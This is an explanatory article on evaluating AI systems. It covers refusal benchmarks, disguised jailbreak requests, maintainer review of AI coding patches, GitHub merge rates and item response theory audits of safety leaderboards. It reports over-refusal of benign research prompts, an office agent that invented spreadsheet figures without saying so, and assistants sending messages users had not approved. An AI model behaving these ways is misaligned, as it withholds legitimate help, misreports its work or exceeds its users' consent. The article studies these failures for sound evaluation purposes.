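| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but had the highest J. Caution alone doesn't explain why Kimi's two refusal rates were so close. If suspicion scores follow bell curves as in the earlier example, a model that separated the prompts as well as Grok and refused 91.5% of the benign ones, as Kimi did, would refuse practically all the dual-use ones, but Kimi failed to refuse nearly 5% of them.

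Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, while J fell from 0.671 to 0.234. Nearly all of this change came after Opus 4.6, whose results were almost the same as Opus 4.5's. Going by the majority of the five replies to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. *RefusalBench* calls this a regression, and for biologists it was one. But Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement on those, and the researchers didn't test jailbreaks, where extra caution might have helped. A lower cutoff for refusing would also produce this fall in J, so the fall doesn't show that Opus 4.7 was worse at telling the prompts apart.

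Refusal rates also differed widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The four Claude models together refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure, but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. A laboratory that mostly predicts structures would therefore get a much lower refusal rate than Claude's average.

### Partial compliance and filters

Models often complied only partially with dual-use prompts, withholding or hedging some of the help. Gemini 3.1 Pro partially complied with 64.3% of the dual-use prompts and refused 17.0%. DeepSeek R1 partially complied with 36.2% and refused none. Nine of the 18 models that RefusalBench classes as frontier refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least a tenth of them.

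J counts these replies as plain answers, so it could underrate a model that routinely leaves out the dangerous details. But giving these replies no credit could also be right, since only 32.4% of the partial replies from those nine models came with a safety-related reason, and nobody has yet checked how much dangerous detail the replies contained. Across all the models, hedged and deflecting replies were more common on benign prompts (18.0%) than on dual-use ones (13.5%), so hedging by itself is poor evidence of caution about risk. For systems trained to give safe partial answers, the tester can replace the first term of J with the share of harmful requests that received no harmful help.

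Filters around the models may have produced many of the refusals. Every Claude refusal on the control prompts came back marked as filtered. The reason codes are weaker evidence. Of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals, 2,218 carried the same code, "safety policy", but the study's rules automatically give that code to any reply that a provider's filter blocks.

The researchers also tried four other system prompts on 36 of the main prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate stayed between 80.6% and 87.2%, while Amazon Nova Pro's rose from zero to 86.7% when the system prompt included an instruction to refuse if in doubt. A filter outside the model would explain why Claude's rate barely changed.

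J may therefore describe a product more than the model inside it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post on the models' system card, describes Fable and Mythos as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. The two products could have quite different refusal rates.

### Weaknesses of the RefusalBench study

The most serious problem is that refusing a dual-use prompt isn't clearly correct. These prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on a treatment. Claude's 100% refusal rate could therefore include many unwarranted refusals, and Gemini's 17.0% could be about right. RefusalBench acknowledges that experts would have to judge whether refusals on its main prompts were warranted, and leaves that to later work.

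J depends heavily on which harmful requests are used. Nemotron's J is 0.064 with the dual-use prompts and 0.889 with the openly harmful control prompts, which moves it from the lower half of the ranking to third place. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the control prompts. RefusalBench prefers the dual-use version because those prompts match the benign ones. It is easier to argue that a model should refuse the control prompts, but they differ from the benign prompts in wording and purpose as well as in risk. Grok has the highest J with either set, and Kimi's is below 0.1 with both, so the finding that refusal rates can badly misrank models holds for both sets.

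The paper also defines a strict refusal inconsistently. In the methods section, the term covers direct refusals and replies with no usable content. In the results section, it covers direct refusals and deflections, and according to a supplement, the main results include all three. The breakdown of dual-use replies matches the definition in the results section. Under the definition in the methods section, GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would be 31.0% instead of 42.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's would be 9.0% instead of 17.0%. The dual-use rates of Kimi, Grok and the Claude models would change by less than a percentage point, so the inconsistency probably matters little for the main comparison.

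Repeated prompts make the results look more precise than they are. Each model's 75 control trials were 15 prompts sent five times each. RefusalBench gives a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for a model that refused all 75. If repeats of a prompt always get the same result, the trials amount to 15 observations, which are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 82%. Under the same assumption, the intervals are about 0.67 to 0.91 for Grok's J of 0.787 and about 0.54 to 0.81 for Opus 4.5's J of 0.671. Grok's lead over Opus 4.5 is therefore uncertain, but its lead over Kimi is far too large to be due to chance.

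All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company in the field, and may mind refusals more than a biosecurity official would. They published the 141 main prompts and their analysis code, so others can check the main results. They withheld the text of the control prompts for safety reasons, so refusals of those prompts, which are the most clearly worth counting, are the hardest to check.

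### Disguised requests

Some attackers disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. Researchers who study these attacks usually send only harmful requests, since a harmless request involves no attack to measure. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 papers on disguised requests and found that nine included no harmless requests. One included a single harmless prompt, and only one reported a false alarm rate on disguised harmless requests.

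They then ran the missing comparison on four small open models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. When the requests were worded plainly, the models refused 38% to 95% of the harmful ones and 1% to 16% of the harmless ones. When the requests were disguised, the models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful ones, so all four looked almost equally safe, but they also refused 30% to 99% of the harmless ones.

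One model refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, and its J fell from 0.82 in plain form to zero. Another refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.61. On a test with only harmful requests, the first model would have ranked as safer, even though it no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

A test that uses only harmful requests can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through three published stages of training. Its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests went from 0.99 to 0.94, a difference chance could explain, while its refusal rate on disguised harmless requests fell from 0.79 to 0.48. J, the difference between the two rates, therefore rose from 0.20 to 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.38 for the increase.

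Many of these "refusals" were unusable replies. The grader had instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant, and one annotator put 63% of the refusals in those categories, while another put 49% there. However, leaving out the replies that repeated the request barely changed J. One model's J was zero with the first disguise but 0.18 with a second, so the size of the effect depends on the disguise. The study also provides no direct evidence about the largest models. Despite these limitations, it still supports including harmless requests, because the difference between the models would not have been visible without those requests.

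### When refusing everything is worth the cost

Few honest users disguise their requests, so a developer might reasonably refuse every disguised request. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. More generally, someone who thinks a single harmful answer could be catastrophic may not care much about J. Whether that person is right depends on how common harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

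Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. With refusal rates H on harmful requests and B on harmless ones, the expected cost per request is

cost = h × (1 − H) × M + (1 − h) × B × R.

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that RefusalBench's dual-use and benign rates apply to the harmful and harmless requests. In a million requests, 10,000 are harmful and 990,000 are harmless, which gives these expected numbers of mistakes:

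| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 1,830 | 29,700 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 470 | 905,850 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 325,710 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 990,000 |

Kimi answers 1,360 fewer harmful requests than Grok but refuses 876,150 more harmless ones. Kimi is therefore the better choice only if answering a harmful request is more than about 640 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. This threshold falls to about 59 if 10% of requests are harmful and rises to about 6,500 if 0.1% are.

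The objection is right that high stakes can justify refusing everything. If 1% of requests are harmful, that policy does less overall harm than Grok once M is more than about 525 times R. But Kimi is still a worse choice than Opus 4.5, which refused more dual-use prompts and far fewer benign ones, and so does less harm whatever M and R are. Opus 4.5 also does less harm than refusing everything, if it really misses nothing. It missed none of the 47 prompts tested, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. At that rate, refusing everything would do less harm once M exceeded about 1,100 times R.

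The formula also shows that J is the right number to rank by when h × M equals (1 − h) × R. The expected cost then simplifies to (1 − h) × R × (1 − J), so the system with the highest J has the lowest expected cost. With 1% harmful requests, this condition holds when M is 99 times R. If M is higher than that, refusals of harmful requests deserve more weight than J gives them. For example, Opus 4.5 has a lower J than Grok, but its expected cost is also lower once M is more than about 160 times R.

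These thresholds are only as accurate as the refusal rates used to calculate them. Kimi and Grok both refused every control prompt, so on those prompts Grok would be the better choice at any ratio. The benign refusal rates come from protein-design requests, and a general assistant whose users mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets would need its own rates. M is hard to estimate because harmful answers vary in severity and a refusal may not prevent the harm.

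R varies too. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The users' average was 3.64 and the professionals' was 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint, but individual ratings varied widely. The survey was small, and most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so the averages may be too low for refusals in general. Interviews with 16 people suggested that a refusal can harm someone in distress, so it is unsafe to treat R as a trivial annoyance in that setting.

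In automated work, one refusal can stop a job. If every step had Opus 4.5's 32.9% chance of a needless refusal, independently of the others, only 14% of five-step jobs would finish, compared with 86% at Grok's 3.0%. A fallback model can prevent some of these failures. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Vals AI published one set of scores that included these fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so buyers can see how much the fallback changes the results.

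*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another LessWrong post, argues that without Fable's cautious filters, users would in practice have had only the older model. It accepts Anthropic's decision to prioritize catching harmful requests, even though the vast majority of requests are not malicious, but urges the company to reduce false alarms.

A developer can also apply different levels of caution to different users. OpenAI uses a more conservative setting for accounts it assesses as higher risk. If 10% of requests from those accounts are harmful, compared with 0.1% from the rest, the ratio of M to R needed to justify a given increase in needless refusals is 1/111 as large for the higher-risk accounts.

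## Comparing completed tasks with what experts and users accept

A grader can apply its rule correctly and still pass work that nobody would use. For example, a program can confirm that an agent's patch fixes a bug, but the project's developers would reject the patch if the code were too hard to maintain. People who say an agent completes software tasks usually mean that the project could use the results, so testers need to know how many of the passing patches the developers would accept.

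To check whether experts and users would accept the outputs that the grader passed, the tester can show a random sample of them to the people who would normally receive such work, without revealing who or what produced each one. The sample should also include human work that similar reviewers have already accepted in practice. The share of this human work that the reviewers now reject gives a rough measure of how inconsistent reviewers are. The tester should also add some outputs that the grader failed, because reviewing only the passes can't reveal acceptable work that the grader rejected.

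### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a check of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks graded by hidden tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks.

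The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged into their code. METR told the maintainers that some patches were by people, but not which ones. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

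Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters that developers disagree about. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passed the tests.

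Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

Maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 58%, so roughly four in ten passes would fall short even by the adjusted standard. METR describes this as "roughly half", and the news site The Decoder used the same figure in its headline, *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The headline doesn't mention that the same maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches.

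The gap is even wider in METR's estimates of time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, so these estimates involve a lot of extrapolation, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

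### What the human baseline corrects

Dividing by 0.68 is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction for grader error, with the maintainers as the grader. It sets their true positive rate to 0.68 and their false positive rate to zero. This assumes that all 47 human patches were acceptable, that maintainers reject acceptable AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to 41% instead of 50%, since (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41.

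The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap is 24 points, but it would be about 16 with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with a baseline of 81%. The study is therefore strong evidence that the gap exists, but much weaker evidence of its size.

The size of the gap also depends on who reviews the patches. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, it's unclear whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's own.

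Some features of the study favoured the AI patches. METR removed leftover debugging files from them and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although a real project would usually want tests. Other features worked against the AI patches. The human patches were final versions that their authors had been able to revise after feedback, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since their projects had merged them years earlier. They also reviewed all the patches without the automated style checks and tests that normally run on a new patch, although METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader.

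METR cautions against reading a score of 60% as meaning that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues unaided. It doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds. Some patches didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke code elsewhere in the project, and others had poor code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. The first two kinds are failures by almost any standard, so the tests had missed real errors as well as style problems.

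The reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. A developer would find the newer patches easier to repair, but acceptance rates don't measure this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

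METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, measured how long patches took to repair. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. The four that had passed all had inadequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

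None out of four is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and the review had no human baseline. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *METR Research Update*, wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. The tasks were also harder than those in the 2026 study, with human patches that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17.

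METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed the tests, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. A developer who starts from such a patch might therefore save most of that time, minus the time needed to read and check the patch. An acceptance rate of zero doesn't reflect this saving, so testers who ask reviewers to accept or reject outputs should also ask how long each rejected output would take to fix.

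### Acceptable patches that fail the tests

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. If the tests often fail good patches, this exaggerates the gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers accept. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly failed patch for only one issue (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found that 59.4% of 138 tasks had flawed tests.

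The two figures come from different samples. OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model often failed. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR didn't choose them at random or for their difficulty.

OpenAI's and METR's figures also count different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a working solution, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would accept a particular patch that had failed. A badly written patch that fails an unfair test counts towards OpenAI's figure but not METR's.

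Even if the sample had been random, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of the patches that failed the tests, which were about 42% of all patches, raw acceptance would rise by 8 points and adjusted acceptance by 12. The gap would then halve to about 12 points. The comparison between the 40% and 68% acceptance rates wouldn't change, because it includes only patches that passed.

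### Trends and newer models

In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5), a difference METR calls only suggestive. If the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

*Are LLMs not getting better*, a LessWrong post replying to the study, goes further than the study and concludes from the same five models that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It predicted each model's acceptance rate from the other four, and assuming a constant rate gave a smaller squared error (0.0100) than fitting a rising line (0.0129). Five models are far too few to show this, because a line through four noisy points will often predict the fifth badly even when the trend is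 real. Commenters objected that METR had mixed flagship models with smaller ones, and that its sample ended before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers regarded as a clear improvement.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a repeat for 2026 models, a benchmark built with more than 20 open-source developers. The developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain and listed what a patch must do before they would merge it. A patch scores zero if it misses any requirement; otherwise it earns a weighted share of points for quality. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

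One FrontierCode task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, so no test of the program's behaviour would detect this. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination, so the maintainer made this a reason to reject the patch.

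We can't tell from FrontierCode whether the gap METR found has narrowed. Programs and language models grade FrontierCode's patches against the developers' criteria, whereas METR's maintainers read each patch without knowing its source. FrontierCode's scores also combine acceptance with quality, and it has no human baseline to divide them by. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells the coding agent Devin, though an Anthropic model scored highest. The benchmark is also changing. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

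### Merge rates on GitHub

Researchers can also look at which changes developers accept in their ordinary work. On GitHub, someone who wants to change a project opens a pull request, and the project's developers decide whether to merge it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Developers merged 71.5% of them.

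This is much higher than the 40% that METR's maintainers accepted, even though METR's patches had already passed tests. But developers on GitHub choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask it for corrections before they merge. Many also merge its work without a formal review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The sample is small, and some developers may have read the code elsewhere, but a merge doesn't guarantee that anyone reviewed the code.

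A rejection can also have little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of unmerged pull requests, 562 of which were still available. In 228 cases (41%), no person had meaningfully engaged with the request. Another 142 (25%) duplicated existing work. Only 133 (24%) failed because of the code itself, mostly because it didn't pass the project's automated checks. The researchers sampled from all five agents to get balanced coverage, so these shares don't apply to the full set, where nearly two-thirds of the requests came from OpenAI Codex.

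The merge rate, like a refusal rate, depends on what researchers put in the denominator. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) started with the same data but kept only the 7,156 requests that were closed, belonged to projects with a permissive licence, and had a review or comment from someone other than the request's creator.

| Agent | Merge rate, all 33,596 requests | Merge rate, 7,156 closed requests with outside feedback |
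|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Copilot's rate rises by 25 points and overtakes Devin's. The second column is better evidence of what people decide after looking at an agent's work, but it leaves out every request that developers merged or ignored without comment. The first column shows how often an agent's requests end up in a project. Neither rate measures code quality, as Pinna and colleagues acknowledge, since merged code can still contain bugs. More merged code also doesn't necessarily lead to more released software.

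### How task mix can reverse a ranking

Merge rates also vary with the kind of task. Across all five agents, Ehsani and colleagues found that developers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make software faster, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will tend to have a higher overall rate than one that mostly fixes bugs.

Suppose developers merge 90% of agent E's documentation changes and 60% of its bug fixes. For agent F, the rates are 80% and 50%, so E's rate is 10 points higher for both. If E submits 20 documentation changes and 80 bug fixes, developers merge 18 + 48 = 66 of its 100 submissions. If F submits 80 documentation changes and 20 bug fixes, they merge 64 + 10 = 74. F has the higher overall rate only because it submits more documentation changes, which developers merge more often. If each agent submitted 50 of each, developers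 would merge 75 of E's submissions and 65 of F's.

Pinna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents within each kind of task. This comparison can also show when task mix does not explain a difference between agents. Ehsani and colleagues report Copilot's merge rate for each kind of task. Applying those rates to Codex's mix of tasks gives an overall rate of 42.6%, almost the same as Copilot's actual 43.0%. The 40-point gap between Codex and Copilot must have other causes, such as differences in code quality, in the projects that use them or in how carefully people review their work. Pinna and colleagues found that Copilot's requests received 4.9 reviews each on average, compared with 1.4 for Codex.

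Even a comparison within one kind of task depends on which requests the researchers include. For changes that add or improve tests, Codex leads Devin by 84% to 50% in the full set, but Devin leads by 64.7% to 59.6% among the requests that Pinna and colleagues kept. Chance could explain the smaller difference.

### Completion with invented data

Reviewers who see only the finished product may not be able to tell how an agent made it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 office tasks to 48 human workers and four AI agent set-ups, and recorded the steps each took. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the scans, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem.

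In another task, an agent struggled to extract numbers from the company reports a user had supplied. It searched the web for reports of the same type and used those instead. The reports were public, so the substitution might have done no harm, but with a company's private files the agent could easily have ended up with the wrong data.

A grader that only checks whether the spreadsheet exists and has the right columns would count the first task as completed. Wang and colleagues used stricter checks at several stages of each task, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the human workers'. Most agents still reached the end of the task, so a count of finished products would have hidden much of this difference. The agents also took 88.3% less time than the human workers on tasks that both completed successfully, which would make the count look even better.

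The agents in this study ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may read scans more reliably. The failure was also partly due to the instructions. When the researchers described to the agent how people did the task, it opened the bills one at a time and filled in the spreadsheet correctly.

Testers can look for invented data by tracing a sample of figures in each output back to the source files. They can also include a few tasks that nobody could complete, such as one with an unreadable file, where the correct result is a message about the problem.

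### Errands completed without permission

An agent can also reach the right result by doing something the user never agreed to. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested personal assistants that send emails, book appointments and spend money in a simulated world. On each run of a task with a trap, they recorded whether the assistant achieved the goal and whether it did anything the user had not approved. The researchers work at Wajo AI, and the study evaluates the company's own assistant, Fo.

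In one kind of trap, the user asks the assistant to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft the user hasn't approved for sending. The assistant should ask before sending it, and a simulated user then says no. Each trap has a matching control in which the user says yes and the assistant has to send the message, so an assistant can't do well by never sending anything.

The table shows results from 60 tasks with traps, each run three times, and from the controls. The first three rows show models given only a one-sentence instruction. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant.

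| System | Goal achieved | No violation | Goal achieved with no violation | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 77% | 59% | 48% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 72% | 56% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 75% | 66% | 94% |
| OpenClaw | 65% | 74% | 50% | 92% |
| Fo without guardrails | 87% | 88% | 81% | 93% |
| Fo | 88% | 94% | 85% | 91% |

GLM 5.3 Flash is slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in goals achieved, but it falls behind when only runs without a violation are counted. Neither difference is large for a test of this size. But more than a third of GLM's successes involved something the user had not agreed to.

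The researchers could calculate this figure only because they scored both outcomes on the same runs. If separate tests had found that GLM achieves the goal in 77% of runs and avoids violations in 59%, the share of runs that did both could be anywhere from 36% to 59%. It would be 36% if every run that missed the goal were free of violations, and 59% if every run without a violation achieved the goal.

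Wajo has an interest in the result, which is a reason for caution about Fo's lead. Fo's instructions, tools and checks were built for this kind of errand, while the other models had almost no instructions. OpenClaw also lacked some of Fo's tools, such as a list of the user's open tasks. The fairest comparison is between Fo with and without its guardrails, which hold back some messages and ask the user first. There were 20 violations in 173 runs without the guardrails and 10 in 172 runs with them. On a separate set of 104 errands, Fo completed about 70% with or without them.

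The guardrails had other drawbacks. Fo passed slightly fewer controls with them, and the privacy guardrail removed a detail that the user had asked to share from most of the messages it changed. On the trap tasks, the simulated user had to reply to Fo 0.82 times per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the models with minimal instructions. Some users would find these interruptions worthwhile, but others would rather do the errand themselves.

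Olieslagers and colleagues also read every violation the graders had flagged. They judged 34 of GLM's 72 to be clear harms and none of Fo's ten. Since Wajo's own staff made these judgements, the graders' original counts are safer to compare. All the rates come from situations designed to tempt an assistant into a mistake, so they don't estimate how often users would encounter such violations in ordinary use. Wajo plans to release the simulated world, the tasks and the graders, which would let people with no stake in Fo repeat the comparison and judge the violations.

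## Testing whether one property lies behind the count

HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains three kinds of item. Standard items are direct requests for something harmful, contextual items put the request inside a longer scenario, and copyright items are requests to reproduce protected text. A model passes an item if the graders judge its reply safe.

Suppose models G and H each take 398 of these items (199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright) and each pass 280. G passes 180 standard, 80 contextual and 20 copyright items, while H passes 130, 60 and 90. Both score 70%, but G passes 90% of the standard items, which are direct requests, and H only 65%. A buyer worried about bomb-making instructions would therefore prefer G, while a music publisher would prefer H because it passes more of the copyright items.

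The two models failed the same number of items. This shows that they are equally good at refusing harmful requests only if a single tendency to refuse lies behind the results on all three kinds of item. If it does, the model with more of that tendency should do at least as well as the other on every kind. But G leads by 50 on the standard items and H leads by 70 on the copyright items. Both leads are too large to be chance, so one tendency can't explain both.

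### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from human testing, lets researchers check this for real models. It gives each system a latent level, θ, which is how much of the property the system has. Nobody observes θ directly. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a system passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

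A system whose level (θ) equals the item's difficulty (b) passes half the time. Discrimination (a) is how sharply the probability of passing rises with θ around that point. If b = 0 and a = 1, a system at θ = 1 passes 73% of the time and a system at θ = −1 passes 27% of the time. If a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two systems much better. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that high difficulty on a safety test means that even fairly safe models tend to respond unsafely.

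Software estimates all these numbers from a table of which systems passed which items. The information that one response gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the system has an even chance of passing. At a 93% chance it is about a quarter as large, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth. A saturated test, on which nearly every system passes nearly every item, therefore gives little information about which system is better. It can still detect an update that makes a model fail items it used to pass.

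A system may also need several levels, such as one for dangerous requests and another for copyright. The formula then adds up a term for each:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−[a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …])).

Extra levels nearly always improve the fit to the data used for fitting, so researchers hide some of the responses, fit each version to the rest, and compare how well the versions predict the hidden ones. A common measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to what happened and a lower average means better predictions. A forecast of 80% for a pass scores 0.22 if the system passes and 1.61 if it fails.

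### The audit of HELM Safety

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five benchmarks into one score. They asked whether a single attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, explains its refusal results. Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure that attribute. On three of them, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the pass rate was 67%.

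The researchers hid a fifth of the HarmBench responses, five times over, and compared several versions of the model:

| Version | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One level, all items discriminate equally | 0.330 |
| One level, discrimination varies | 0.470 |
| One level, discrimination varies, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 |
| Three levels (standard, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 |
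| Seven levels (one per harm topic) | 0.255 |

Three levels beat the best single level in all five rounds. The single level's log-loss of 0.322 is equivalent to giving the actual result a 72% chance each time, and the three levels' 0.258 is equivalent to giving it 77%. Predicting the overall 67% pass rate for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63, so a single level and the items' difficulties already account for most of the predictable variation. The audit is good evidence that HarmBench measures more than one thing, but not that its total is useless for prediction.

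The 0.470 probably comes from a problem in fitting the model. The paper's figures imply that this version fitted even its own training data worse than the equal-discrimination version, which shouldn't happen because the equal-discrimination version is a special case of it. The main result doesn't depend on the 0.470, because with equal discrimination throughout, going from one level to three still cuts the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

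Copyright is the most distinct of the three levels. The standard and contextual levels correlate at 0.785 across models, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two levels still predicted better than one in every round, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the single level was the same version that had fitted the full set badly. They say the result supports some remaining structure but doesn't establish two distinct attributes. Someone who drops the copyright items could reasonably treat the rest as roughly one scale.

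### Items that equally able models answer differently

If one attribute explains the responses, two models with the same level of it should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. If their chances differ depending on the developer, the item shows differential item functioning. One developer's models can be safer on average without any item showing this, because the comparison is only between models at the same level.

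The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, sorted into three bands by estimated level. Suppose that in one band six of eight OpenAI models pass an item, and two of four Anthropic models do. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one ratio:

ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N),

where A and B are the first developer's passes and failures in a band, C and D are the second's, and N is the number of models in the band. A ratio of 1 means no difference. To decide which ratios were too extreme to be chance, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of these.

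They flagged 13 of the 398 items when they used one overall score, but only one when they used separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items. This can happen if one developer's models resemble G and another's resemble H. Matching on the total would pair these models, and many copyright items would then seem to favour the second developer. Matching on the copyright score would remove the difference.

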